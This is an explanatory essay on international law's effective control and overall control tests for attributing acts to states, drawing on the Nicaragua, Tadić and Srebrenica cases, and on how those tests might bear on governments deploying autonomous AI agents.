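# Effective control tests in international law and autonomous AI agents

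## How does international law decide that an act belongs to a state?

Effective control is a test that international courts use to decide when a state is responsible for the acts of people who are not its officials. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, set out the test in 1986, in a case about rebels whom the United States had funded in Nicaragua. In 1999 the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test, overall control, and lawyers have argued about the two ever since. The International Court of Justice applied effective control again in 2007, to the genocide at Srebrenica in Bosnia. Both tests grew out of wars in which a foreign government backed an armed group. Governments now also give work to AI agents, software that pursues a goal over many steps without asking permission for each one, and it is far from obvious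 that a test made for rebels is useful there.

The tests belong to the law of state responsibility. A state is a legal person that can sign and break treaties, but a human being has to sign the treaty, fire the gun or stamp the passport. The International Law Commission (2007), the United Nations body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, writes that "the State cannot act of itself". The law therefore needs rules to decide which human acts count as the state's own. Lawyers call this attribution.

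International law does not attribute to a state everything its nationals and companies do, although the Commission's commentary notes that in theory it could. It does this to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organisation, and to recognise that people can act on their own account. A government's help in causing an event also does not make the event an act of the state. For example, a ministry that licenses a factory is one of the causes of the factory's smoke, but the smoke is not an act of the state. The Commission calls attribution a "normative operation", meaning that it depends on legal criteria rather than factual causation.

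Those criteria are set out in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission (2001) completed and the UN General Assembly took note of in Resolution 56/83 of 12 December 2001. Although the Articles are not a treaty, courts and governments widely accept them as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states consistently follow them and consider them legally binding.

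### Attribution and breach

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is both attributable to the state and a breach of one of its international obligations.

In November 1979 militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran. If Iranian soldiers had done this on duty, Iran would clearly have breached its obligation to leave foreign embassies alone and protect them. But the militants were private persons, and the International Court of Justice held that their original assault could not be attributed to Iran. Suppose instead that an Iranian ministry had ordered desks from a foreign supplier and refused to pay. The ministry is part of the state, so the refusal is the state's act, but breaking a contract does not in itself break international law. Something more has to happen, such as the state's courts denying the supplier a hearing.

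A state can be responsible for failing to act as well as for acting. The International Law Commission says that states have brought claims over omissions at least as often as over positive acts. In the embassy case, Iran was responsible from the start for failing to protect the embassy when its authorities should have stepped in, which is a different wrong from seizing it. The distinction will matter a good deal for AI agents, because a state may be responsible for failing to prevent what an agent did even if the agent's conduct was not the state's act.

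Attributing an act to a state does not determine whether the act was lawful, which depends on the particular treaty or customary rule that applies.

### The routes to attribution

Articles 4 to 11 list the ways conduct can become an act of the state. A state is not responsible for conduct outside these articles unless it has given a special undertaking. Five of the articles are relevant here.

Article 4 covers state organs, the bodies and officials that belong to the state, from a head of government to a village mayor or a police constable. If a body works as a state organ, the government cannot escape responsibility for its acts by denying it official status under domestic law.

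Article 5 covers bodies outside the state that national law empowers to exercise some governmental authority. If a private railway company has police powers, its arrest of a passenger is an act of the state, while its sale of a ticket is not.

Article 7 attributes the acts of officials and empowered bodies to the state even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so long as they act in an official capacity.

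Under Article 8, the acts of people with no official standing count as acts of a state if the state instructed them to carry out those acts, or directed or controlled them as they did so.

Under Article 11, conduct that was not the state's when it happened becomes the state's if, and to the extent that, the state acknowledges it and adopts it as its own. In the Tehran case, the Court treated the continuing detention of the hostages as an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities had approved the occupation and decided to keep it going. The Commission adds that approval alone is not usually enough, since governments approve of many things without meaning to take responsibility for them.

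(The remaining articles deal with rarer situations: officials on loan from another state, private persons who take over public functions when the authorities have collapsed, and rebels who win.)

Control tests arise under Article 8 because it covers actors connected to the state only by a factual relationship, and somebody has to decide how strong that relationship must be. A soldier's acts belong to the state because he is a soldier, regardless of how closely his commander supervised him. The railway company's arrests belong to the state because a statute gave the company police powers. The Commission is explicit that Article 5 applies even where the company uses its own discretion, with no need to show that the state controlled what it did.

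Under Article 8, instructions, direction and control are alternatives, so a claimant needs to prove only one of them, but it must relate to the specific conduct complained of. State ownership of a company is not enough by itself. When a state-owned oil company took over private property in Iran, the tribunal hearing the claim did not attribute the seizure to the state, because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct the company to do it. Article 8 does not specify how much control is enough, and effective control and overall control are two answers to that question.

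### Fault, crime and civil liability

A claimant does not generally have to prove that a state intended harm. Unless the rule in question contains a mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters", in the Commission's words. The rule against genocide does contain one, an intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group. Other obligations require reasonable care, so a state breaches them only by failing to take it. Similarly, a claimant does not have to prove damage unless the rule requires it. A state that agrees by treaty to enact a uniform law and does not do so breaches the treaty even if no other state can show a loss.

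Most rules of international law can be breached without intent, so applying them to AI agents does not usually require deciding whether software can intend anything. For example, a state that must keep its aircraft out of its neighbour's airspace breaches that rule when one of its aircraft enters. Where a rule does require intent, as with genocide, a claimant would presumably have to show that officials had it, and an AI agent's involvement could make that harder.

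State responsibility is also distinct from criminal guilt. In the 2007 case in which Bosnia and Herzegovina accused Serbia of genocide, one argument against the claim was that international law does not recognise crimes by states, and that the Genocide Convention is about prosecuting individuals. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the Court held that the Convention also places obligations on states, separate from the criminal liability of individuals, and that a state's responsibility for breaching them is "not of a criminal nature". A finding of state responsibility does not send anyone to prison, but it requires the state to stop the wrong if it is continuing and to make reparation.

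The International Law Commission recognises a single regime of state responsibility for every breach of international law, with no division into civil and criminal branches. It is therefore misleading to think of state responsibility as an international version of being sued for negligence. National law does not determine whether an act is internationally wrongful. Under Article 3 of the Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, an act can be lawful under national law and still be wrongful internationally, and an act that a national court has struck down may breach no international rule.

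Domestic liability law and the international law of state responsibility differ most over foresight. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that legal responsibility for a human agent's acts or a machine's failure depends on what the person in charge could foresee and what precautions that person took. A government department might therefore win a negligence suit in a domestic court by showing that it had tested its software properly and could not have expected the fault. Under international law, showing this would not stop an official's act from being the state's act, and it would help the state argue that it had breached no obligation only if the obligation was to take care.

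### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions through software tools without anyone approving each one. For example, a system that drafts a letter, sends it, reads the reply and pays the invoice is an agent, but a chatbot that drafts a letter for an official to sign is not.

*Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) similarly describes a move from tools that answer questions to systems that act, with a person setting the goal and the boundaries instead of directing each step. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which the human user keeps, from solution autonomy, which the agent receives. The agent works out how to reach the user's goal, changes its plan as information comes in, and deals directly with outside systems, where it may start transactions and make payments.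 It may also recruit other AI systems as assistants, creating a delegation chain in which a human instructs an agent, which instructs other agents, which act. Because the agent chooses the means, its actions can surprise the person who set the goal.

Whoever deploys an AI agent gives it a goal and the tools to pursue it, meaning the programs and accounts it can operate. They also set permissions for using those tools, such as allowing the agent to read a database but not delete from it. Finally, they decide how long the agent runs before a person reviews what it has done.

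A recent example comes from the United States Department of Agriculture. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports on a talk that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the department, gave at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. Rojas said that after staffing and contract cuts, the department no longer has the resources to keep a person involved in AI tasks, so the tools will have to do the work "and then report back to us". He wants the agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and would let them run without a person only where an agency has sound risk management, well-separated networks and continuous monitoring. Rojas was describing where he wants the department to go, and his description includes all four things: a goal (the work), tools (many supplied by vendors), narrow permissions, and a period that runs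 until the agent reports back.

The Pentagon seems to be moving faster, at least by number of agents. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One page sponsored by Google and promoting its agent-building tool, reports that American defence personnel have deployed more than half a million custom agents. That is a vendor's figure, and it doesn't show how many of those agents can do anything of consequence without approval, though even a small share would be a lot of agents.

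### Whose act, and who could stop it?

At the same conference, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop and said that a person who hands a gun to a child is still responsible for what follows. Rojas had explained how to keep an agent within bounds, while Phogat was talking about who is responsible if it goes outside them. These two issues are easy to confuse, especially when both are discussed as "control".

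Attribution concerns whose act it was. Practical control, as the term is used here, is the real ability of humans to foresee, steer or stop what an agent does, regardless of who is legally responsible. The two can differ even when everyone involved is human. If a soldier on duty opens fire against orders, the shooting is the state's act even if his commander had no chance of stopping him. The original seizure of the embassy was not Iran's act, although the Iranian authorities had every chance to act against the militants. Article 11 shows the difference most clearly, because it allows a state to adopt an act that is already over and that nobody can still steer.

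Reed and colleagues worry that autonomous AI can break the link between control and responsibility. They are writing about business regulation, where the law has assumed that the people it holds responsible control the technology they use. The law of state responsibility has never generally required that link. For organs and empowered bodies, attribution depends on status or legal authority, and a deploying state (one whose officials put an agent to work) could not escape responsibility for those officials' own conduct by arguing that it had lost control of them. Attribution depends on control only under Article 8, where the word has a legal meaning that may differ from an engineer's. Narrow permissions and a monitoring team are directly relevant to whether anyone could have stopped an agent, but whether they matter for attribution depends on which article applies and, under Article 8, on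 how courts have interpreted control.

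## What does the effective control test require?

The effective control test arose from a case about a rebel war in Nicaragua, which began after the Sandinista movement came to power in July 1979, when President Anastasio Somoza fell. According to the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), some of Somoza's supporters, especially former members of his National Guard, took up arms against the new government. The United States at first gave the Sandinistas economic aid, but ended it in April 1981, citing reports that they were helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. It then began to back the rebels, who became known as the contras. Their two main groups were the FDN, near the Honduran border, and the ARDE, near the Costa Rican border.

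Nicaragua sued the United States before the Court in April 1984. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction. After losing that argument, it took no further part, so only Nicaragua presented witnesses and argument on the merits. Nicaragua still failed to persuade the judges that the contras' acts were acts of the United States.

### What the United States gave the contras

The International Court of Justice (1986) found that American authorities "largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized" the FDN. The United States funded the contras' military activities from 1981 until 30 September 1984, after which Congress allowed only humanitarian aid and intelligence sharing. According to press reports before the Court, the contras grew from 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983.

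Much of the detail came from Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader who gave a sworn statement. He said that the CIA paid salaries to the FDN's directors, including him, and delivered the group's rifles, mortars, uniforms, boots and radios. Argentine officers on the CIA's payroll did the first training, and CIA staff gradually replaced them. The agency also passed on intelligence about Nicaraguan troop movements, which it gathered from aircraft, satellites and intercepted radio and telephone traffic.

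The United States also influenced the contras' leadership and fighting. Chamorro said that the CIA chose or approved the FDN's political junta and general staff. In 1983 the CIA told the group not to destroy farms and crops, and in 1984 it told them to do so. The Court accepted that the contras had planned a number of operations at least in close collaboration with American advisers, but not that the United States had devised all their strategy and tactics. Nicaragua's lawyers had pointed out that new money from Washington preceded every contra offensive. The Court replied that the contras may well have needed the money to attack, but that this did not show that the United States had planned each attack.

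In 1983 the CIA also produced a Spanish manual on psychological operations in guerrilla warfare. It advised on how to "neutralize" judges, police and security officials in front of an assembled local population. Chamorro said about 2,000 copies went to the FDN, after he had some pages torn out and replaced. A congressional committee blamed negligence and found that hardly anyone at the CIA except the author had paid the manual much attention.

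### Complete dependence and effective control

Nicaragua accused the contras of kidnapping, torture, rape and the killing of prisoners and civilians, and wanted the Court to attribute all of it to the United States. It argued that the contras were mercenaries with no real autonomy, so their acts were acts of the United States.

In paragraphs 109 to 112 of the judgment, the International Court of Justice considered whether the contras were so dependent on and controlled by the United States that the law should treat them as an American state organ. Lawyers now call this the complete dependence test. If the contras had met it, everything they did in that role would have counted as an act of the United States, and Nicaragua would not have needed to show who had ordered any particular killing.

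The judges said no, although they found that the contras had been completely dependent on American aid in its first years. A committee of the House of Representatives had called the contras an independent force and said that the United States could control them only by stopping the aid. The Court thought this showed, if anything, how much control the United States could have had, since the contras needed the aid so badly. But the evidence was too weak to show how far the United States had used that potential, and there was no clear evidence that it had exercised enough control "in all fields". The contras had also gone on fighting after Congress cut off military aid. Dependence is therefore not enough by itself, even if it is complete for a time, because the state must also have used it to exercise control.

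In paragraph 115 of the Nicaragua judgment, the Court accepted that some of the contras' acts might be attributable to the United States even if the contras were not a US organ. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" during which the abuses took place. The Court held that it would not be enough for the United States to have played a preponderant or even decisive part in financing, organising, training, supplying and equipping the contras, in selecting their targets and in planning their operations as a whole. General control over a highly dependent force would also be insufficient.

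The Court reasoned that the contras could well have committed such abuses without American control. A rebel with an American rifle, on a raid that American advisers helped to plan, can still decide for himself to shoot a prisoner. The Court concluded in paragraph 116 that the contras remained responsible for their own acts and the United States for its own, including its support for them. It therefore did not have to decide whether the contras had committed the abuses.

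The effective control test is narrower than the complete dependence test. It applies to a particular operation, and a claimant who meets it can attribute to the state only what happened in that operation. Complete dependence concerns the whole relationship between a state and a group, and proving it allows a claimant to attribute all the group's conduct in that capacity.

### What the United States was responsible for

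The United States still lost most of the case. The International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to three, that the country had broken the rule against intervening in another state's affairs by training, arming, equipping, financing and supplying the contras. These acts were easy to attribute to the United States because its own officials had carried them out.

The Court treated the manual in the same way. By fourteen votes to one, it held that the United States had encouraged breaches of humanitarian law, the law that protects people in war, by distributing the manual when responsible officials knew at least of allegations that the contras were already committing abuses. But it found no basis for attributing to the United States any abuses the contras might then have committed.

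The Court attributed some of the violence to the United States. In late 1983 and early 1984, attackers in speedboats mined three Nicaraguan ports, blew up an oil pipeline and fired rockets at a naval base. The contras had publicly claimed responsibility for the mining, but Chamorro said a CIA official had instructed him to issue the press release. The Court found that the President had authorised the operation and that the men who laid the mines were paid by the CIA and acted on its instructions, under the supervision of American agents. The CIA called such people "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets". The Court also attributed the other attacks to the United States because Americans had taken part in their planning, direction and support, although nobody had proved that American military personnel took a direct part.

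The judges removed other attacks from the list for lack of evidence. One was a light aircraft's attack on Managua's airport in September 1983. A press report said the ARDE had bought the plane from the CIA, but there was no evidence that the CIA had planned the raid or that its people had taken part.

It is unclear whether the speedboat attacks are an example of effective control. The Court attributed them to the United States in paragraphs 80 and 86, well before it formulated the test, and did not use the phrase "effective control" there. Kubo Mačák's *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* (2016) reports that Lindsey Cameron and Vincent Chetail read them that way. If they are right, the attacks are the best available example of what meets the test. But the mining, at least, could just as well be a case of the United States giving instructions.

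### Srebrenica

In July 1995 the army of Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serbs' breakaway state, captured the town of Srebrenica and began killing its Muslim men. Bosnia had already sued the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro, for genocide. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice considered in turn the possible grounds for attributing the killings to Yugoslavia.

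The Court first considered formal status. Bosnia argued that the Bosnian Serb officers, including their commander, General Ratko Mladić, were really Yugoslav officers because Belgrade had paid their salaries and had handled Mladić's promotion in June 1994. The Court was not convinced that Belgrade had paid Mladić, and held that it would not have mattered much if it had. The president of Republika Srpska appointed officers like him to their commands, and they acted on behalf of Republika Srpska, so a Yugoslav salary did not make them Yugoslav organs.

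The Court then stated the complete dependence test more sharply than it had in 1986. The group must be "merely the instrument" of the state and lack any real autonomy, and such a finding must be exceptional. The judges explained that without this test, a state could escape responsibility by acting through a group whose independence was fictitious.

The Bosnian Serbs did not meet this test. The judges accepted that the Bosnian Serbs could not have carried out their most important military activities without Yugoslav support. But the two leaderships had disagreed about strategy around the time of the massacres, and the judges treated this as evidence that the Bosnian Serbs had a "qualified, but real, margin of independence". A group can therefore depend heavily on a state and still fall outside the test if it has some independence.

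The International Court of Justice called the remaining ground, Article 8, "a completely separate issue", which settled that the 1986 judgment contained two tests. Under Article 8, a claimant must show that the killers acted on the state's instructions or under its effective control in each operation in which violations occurred. It need not show that they depended on the state in general. The state is responsible because its own organs gave the instructions or exercised the control, not because the killers became state organs.

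Bosnia objected that this did not suit genocide, which can consist of many separate acts in different places and at different times. It wanted the Court to assess Belgrade's control over the whole body of operations. The judges refused, because the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrong unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule. (They also rejected the Yugoslavia tribunal's overall control test.)

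The Court had plenty of evidence of contact between Belgrade and the Bosnian Serbs. On 14 July 1995, after the enclave had fallen to Bosnian Serb forces, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, met President Slobodan Milošević and pressed him to let aid workers in. According to a United Nations report that the Court quoted, Milošević apparently agreed, but claimed that he did not control the matter. Mladić arrived a few hours later, and with Milošević's intervention the parties seemed to reach an agreement in principle. Bosnia also relied on testimony from Milošević's criminal trial about his sway over the Bosnian Serb leaders, but the Court considered this testimony to be about influence rather than control.

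Two studies from 2002 did more damage to Bosnia's case. The Netherlands Institute for War Documentation concluded that Belgrade had known of the planned attack on Srebrenica, and recorded that two Western intelligence services thought the operations had been coordinated with Belgrade. But it found no evidence that Yugoslav soldiers or security agents had helped to prepare the executions. A CIA history found signs that Yugoslav units may have joined the battle, but none that forces under Belgrade's direction had joined the massacres. The Court concluded that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without Belgrade's instructions or effective control.

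The Court reached a similar result on the Scorpions, a paramilitary group that had killed people near Trnovo. Two intercepted messages described the Scorpions as a unit of Serbia's interior ministry. However, Serbia identified the senders as Bosnian Serb police officials, and neither message was addressed to Belgrade. The Court did not find the messages enough to show that the Scorpions were a Serbian organ, and it found no proof that Belgrade had instructed or controlled them.

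The International Court of Justice had little doubt that the killers used resources that came at least partly from Yugoslav aid. As with the contras, this aid did not make the killings acts of the state that sent it. Whether Serbia had failed in its own duty to prevent genocide was a separate question.

*Armed Activities* (2005) came between the two judgments. The Democratic Republic of the Congo brought the case against Uganda, partly over Ugandan support for Congolese rebels. Mačák cites it for the point that training and military support are not enough to establish control.

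### Instructions, direction and control

Article 8 sets out three links: instructions, direction and control. Mačák argues from how the International Law Commission drafted the article that each is a separate ground for attribution, though many lawyers treat two or more of them as the same.

The 1974 draft, by the Italian jurist Roberto Ago, covered only people who were in fact "acting on behalf of" the state, by which Ago meant people whom a state organ had actually appointed to carry out a particular task. In 1998 James Crawford, who had taken over the project, proposed to cover people acting on a state's instructions or "under the direction and control of" that state. He argued that express instructions are very hard to prove in the operations a state would most want to hide. He also read the Nicaragua judgment as allowing attribution where a state had commanded and controlled a particular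 operation. Lawyers now consider that judgment strict, but Crawford used it to support a broader article. The Commission's drafting committee then changed "direction and control" to "direction or control" because it did not want claimants to have to prove both.

This history is good evidence that a claimant need not prove both direction and control, but weaker evidence that the drafters meant something different by each word. Crawford himself later treated "direction or control" as a single standard, and another writer has defended the same reading by pointing to the lack of a comma before the "or". Antonio Cassese, a judge on the Yugoslavia tribunal, grouped direction with instructions, since both involve telling someone to do something. Mačák admits that neither courts nor scholars have settled what direction means. Still, in 2007 the International Court of Justice listed giving instructions,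 providing direction and exercising effective control as alternatives, which fits Mačák's view better than the others.

Instructions are the simplest of the three. A state tells a particular person or group, who accepts a subordinate role, to do something. Mačák's example is a government that instructs a university's IT department to flood a chosen target with internet traffic until it fails. The attack is then an act of the state, but it would not be if the government had called on patriotic hackers in general to attack its enemies. Before the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, Ayatollah Khomeini had urged young Iranians to step up their attacks on the United States. The Court did not treat this as an authorisation to seize the embassy. But if a state's instructions are vague and still show that it wanted to authorise unlawful conduct, the state bears the risk of how others interpret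 the details.

According to Mačák, direction requires a continuing relationship in which the state guides a subordinate without having to expressly order each act. Threats or payments can be evidence of such a relationship. Mačák applies this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that reportedly destroyed about a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. No state has officially admitted to making it. According to the reports Mačák cites, separate teams, some linked to organised cybercrime, wrote parts of the program and probably did not know about the larger project. If a state paid and managed those teams over a long period, its role was probably too continuous to count as instructions and too distant to count as control. It would count as direction, if Mačák is right that direction is a separate ground of attribution.

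The effective control test requires the state to have control over the operation itself. Mačák says that the state must take part in planning the operation, choose its targets and support it throughout. He also quotes the international lawyer Stefan Talmon, who wrote that the state must be able to control how the operation begins, is carried out and ends.

This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 115 of the Nicaragua judgment, where the Court held that even a decisive part in selecting targets and planning was not enough. This is most likely because the Court was thinking of the contras' campaign as a whole, while Mačák has a single operation in mind. But the difficulty is real, since the Court has ruled out many things as insufficient for effective control and said very little about what would be enough.

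### A checklist for effective control

A claimant who relies on effective control has to deal with four points.

1. **Which operation?** The claimant must identify the operation in which the wrong took place and show that the state controlled that operation. Control over a whole campaign is too general, but the claimant does not have to show control over every unlawful act within the operation.

2. **What kind of influence?** State organs must have had a hold over how the operation was run. Money, weapons, training and intelligence are not enough by themselves, and neither are encouragement or a common aim. For example, Mačák discusses a Chinese hacking group whose targets seemed to match its government's interests. That may suggest political sympathy, but it does not show that anyone in the government was in charge.

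3. **Exercised, or merely available?** The state must have used its control. The power to cut off a group's money is only a potential for control, and so is the power that every state has over people on its own territory. Talmon's phrase "able to control" could suggest that the ability is sufficient, but the International Court of Justice wrote in 2007 of control that the state "exercised".

4. **Proved how?** The claimant has to supply the evidence, and the evidence has to be clear. In 1986 the International Court of Justice refused to attribute a second manual, on sabotage, to the United States because only newspaper reports linked it to the CIA. It also discounted part of Chamorro's statement as probably hearsay. It was willing to draw some inferences: when President Reagan would not comment on CIA involvement in an attack on the port of Corinto, the Court took this as an admission that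 the United States had something to do with it, though not that American personnel were directly involved.

How a court defines the operation can matter a great deal. At Srebrenica, the evidence tied Belgrade more closely to the attack on the town than to the later executions, and the judges gave more weight to the evidence about the executions. If they had treated the capture of the town and the killing of its men as one operation, Bosnia's case would have looked stronger. It might well have failed anyway, since knowing about an attack, or even coordinating it, does not amount to controlling it. Neither judgment explains where one operation ends and the next begins.

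### Keeping proxies at arm's length

The test protects states from responsibility for what other people chose to do. In 2007 the International Court of Justice called it a fundamental principle that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, meaning the conduct of people who act on its behalf. Mačák adds a practical argument that if attribution were easier, governments could more easily make unfounded accusations against their rivals, which could quickly escalate a conflict over cyberattacks.

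An obvious objection to the test is that a government can avoid responsibility by keeping its distance from its proxies' operations. It can pay, arm and train a rebel army, and even help choose its targets, but as long as it takes no part in running particular raids, the rebels' atrocities are not legally its acts. A government that sends officers to supervise the raids, perhaps to prevent atrocities, comes closer to being responsible for any that occur. Mačák quotes critics who make a similar complaint about cyber operations, that the test makes it "far too easy for governments to hide". Cassese called the test "very exacting" and thought it raised serious problems of evidence.

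The complete dependence test is one answer to this objection, because it is meant to catch groups that are independent only in name. But the test is so strict that neither the contras nor the Bosnian Serbs met it, and a government can avoid it by leaving its proxy a little room to disagree.

A better answer is that a state remains responsible for the help it gives. The International Court of Justice ordered the United States to make reparation for arming and financing the contras, although it did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States. This gives governments a reason to be careful, but it isn't a full substitute for attribution, because it works only where some rule forbids the help itself, and the state owes reparation for the help, not for everything the proxy did with it. Nicaragua had asked for an immediate award of at least $370.2 million. The Court declined and left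 the amount to a later stage. It noted that the finance minister's evidence of Nicaragua's losses rested on a wider view of American responsibility than the judges had accepted.

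## What does the overall control test require, and which test is the law?

The overall control test comes from the criminal trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Prosecutors charged him over crimes in the prison camps that Bosnian Serbs ran in the Prijedor area of Bosnia in 1992. The UN Security Council had set up the ICTY in 1993 to try individuals, so no state was a party to the case, and the tribunal could not hold Yugoslavia or any other state responsible. But it could not settle all the charges against Tadić without deciding whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf.

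### Why a criminal court needed a control test

Some of the charges against Tadić were for "grave breaches", a class of serious war crimes under the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The tribunal could convict him of these only if the war was international, and the war in Bosnia at first appeared to be a civil war between Bosnian Muslims, Croats and Serbs. In its appeal judgment, the ICTY (1999) explained that a civil war can become international if either another state sends in its own troops or some of the fighters act on another state's behalf.

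The trial judges had found that the war was international until 19 May 1992, when the Yugoslav army formally withdrew from Bosnia. For the period after that, they applied the effective control test from the Nicaragua case, decided that the Bosnian Serb army did not meet it, and acquitted Tadić of the grave breaches. The prosecution appealed, arguing that the law of state responsibility was irrelevant and that a "demonstrable link" between the Bosnian Serb army and Yugoslavia was enough. The defence admitted such a link but said that the trial judges had used the right test.

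The appeal judges looked first at the law of war. The Third Geneva Convention, which protects prisoners of war, covers militias "belonging to a Party to the conflict", and the judges took this to mean that the party must have some control over the militia. They found nothing in the law of war about how much control was needed, so they turned to the law of state responsibility. They reasoned that applying either body of law first requires deciding when a person without official status acts for a state. If the Bosnian Serb soldiers were acting for Yugoslavia, then Yugoslavia could be responsible for what they did, and the war they were fighting was international. Much of the later dispute is about whether this reasoning was sound.

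### Support plus a role in planning

Under the ICTY's test, a state has overall control of an organised armed group if it supports the group, for example by financing, training or equipping it, and also has a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions. The state need not plan every operation, choose the targets or give instructions for any particular act. Once it has overall control, all the group's activities count as acts of the state, even those the state told the group not to carry out.

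Support alone is not enough to establish overall control. The judges pointed out that several governments had given money, weapons or a territorial base to national liberation movements such as the African National Congress and the Palestine Liberation Organization. The states fighting those movements had not attributed the movements' acts to those governments.

A claimant needs more extensive and compelling evidence of control if the group is fighting outside the controlling state's territory, or if civil strife has weakened the state's authority at home. But control may be easier to establish if the state is a neighbour that wants some of the territory the group is fighting over.

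The overall control test is inconsistent with the effective control test. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that even a decisive part in financing the contras and planning their operations as a whole would not make their abuses acts of the United States. Under the ICTY's test, a group's acts are acts of the state if the state finances the group and helps plan its operations in general. The ICTY correctly cited Nicaragua for the point that aid is not enough, but the American role had gone some way beyond aid, and the contras might well have met the overall control test.

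### Organised groups and everyone else

The ICTY did not apply overall control to individuals or to groups without a military structure. For them it kept a stricter rule, under which the state must have given specific instructions for the wrongful act or publicly approved it afterwards. For instance, if a government has general authority over a man who blows up a foreign power station, the explosion is the government's act only if it instructed him to do it or publicly approved it afterwards.

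The judges added a qualification for lawful tasks that go wrong. If a government asks a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat and the detective seriously mistreats the diplomat instead, the government is responsible because it asked him to do the job, even though it never asked for the mistreatment. The judges reasoned by analogy with a government's responsibility for officials who exceed their authority.

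The judges treated organised groups differently because such a group has a structure, a chain of command and rules, and its members normally follow its standards and obey its leader instead of acting on their own. A state that controls the group as a whole therefore does not need to instruct each member. The same features make the group resemble a state organ, and a state answers for its organs even when they disobey. The judges relied here on a 1926 decision by a claims commission. Mexican soldiers who had been ordered to protect some Americans from a mob instead joined the attack, and the Americans were killed. The commission held Mexico responsible, and remarked that soldiers who loot or injure people are always breaking some order, so a state that could plead disobedience would never be liable for such acts.

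This reasoning has a gap in it. A chain of command is a good reason to think that fighters obey their commander, but it is no reason to think that the commander obeys a foreign government. In the ICTY's test, the state's part in planning has to supply that missing link, and helping to plan a campaign is some way short of being able to give orders to the person who runs it. (The definition of an organised group also matters for whether a team of AI agents could be one.)

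A third test covered people who acted as part of a state's structure without formally belonging to it. One example was Pieter Menten, a Dutchman who wore a German uniform and served with German special forces in Poland during killings of civilians in 1941. A Dutch court treated him as a functionary of the enemy.

### How the tribunal applied the test

The Yugoslav army had withdrawn from Bosnia in May 1992 largely by renaming part of its forces the Bosnian Serb army. The renamed army kept the same weapons and suppliers, and mostly the same commanders. Yugoslavia still paid its officers, including some who were not from Bosnia, and Yugoslav units still fought alongside it. The trial judges had thought that the two armies were allies and that the payments showed only a potential for control.

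The appeal judges disagreed. They thought Belgrade had tried to look as if it was obeying the Security Council's demand to withdraw, and that the trial judges had largely believed it. They concluded that the Bosnian Serb and Yugoslav forces were still one army under the general staff in Belgrade, so the war had remained international. They found Tadić guilty on nine additional counts, according to the ICTY press release *Tadic Case* (1999).

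If the Yugoslav and Bosnian Serb armies were one army, the ICTY may not have needed a new test. Gabrielle Kirk McDonald, the trial judge who dissented, had called the creation of the Bosnian Serb army "a legal fiction" and found that it was Yugoslavia's agent under the ICJ's existing complete dependence test.

The international lawyer Marko Milanović centres his criticism on this omission. *State Responsibility for Genocide* (Milanović, 2006) finds much of the ICTY's reasoning compelling, but argues that it rests on the false premise that effective control was the Nicaragua judgment's only test for people who are not officials. The appeal judges had considered whether the judgment contained two tests, and concluded that its passages on dependence and effective control described a single test.

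Milanović seems to be right about this, and in 2007 the ICJ read its earlier judgment as he did. His point weakens one of the ICTY's main arguments, which is that the effective control test lets a state escape responsibility by acting through private persons. The complete dependence test already covers groups that depend completely on a state. But most proxies probably have some independence, so that test would not cover them.

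### The ICJ's reply

Bosnia relied on Tadić in its case over Srebrenica, so the ICJ had to address that judgment. The Court gave great weight to the ICTY's findings of fact, but not to its views on general international law. The ICTY tried people, not states, and the Court thought the tribunal had not needed to rule on state responsibility to decide Tadić's case.

The Court also said that the degree of state involvement needed to make a war abroad international need not be the same as the degree needed to make the state responsible for a particular act. It said that overall control might well be suitable for classifying wars, but did not decide the point. It rejected the test for state responsibility because the test stretches the connection between what a state's organs do and what the state is responsible for "almost to breaking point".

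Oddly, the Bosnian Serb army could therefore be acting for Yugoslavia when a court decides what kind of war it was fighting, but not when a court decides who was responsible for its crimes. In a separate opinion, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who presided over the Tadić appeal, had argued that a state can use force through an army without being responsible for every crime the army commits, so proving the use of force should take less than proving responsibility. He thought the appeal judges needed to decide only whether Yugoslavia was using force through the Bosnian Serbs, and had no reason to depart from the Nicaragua judgment.

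The International Law Commission had already taken a similar position in its 2001 commentary on Article 8. It wrote that Tadić raised different legal issues on different facts, and that whether a state controlled particular conduct was in any event "a matter for appreciation in each case". The Commission's requirement that control relate to the specific conduct complained of is much closer to effective control than to overall control, even though this passage sounds neutral between the tests.

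### Cassese's defence of Tadić

Cassese (2007), one of the judges who decided the Tadić appeal, wrote the best-known defence of the ICTY's test, *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*. He accepts that Tadić was not a case about state responsibility, but argues that this does not matter because international courts often have to apply rules from other branches of the law to decide their cases. Human rights courts, for example, apply criminal law. In his view, a critic of Tadić has to show that the ICTY got the law of state responsibility wrong.

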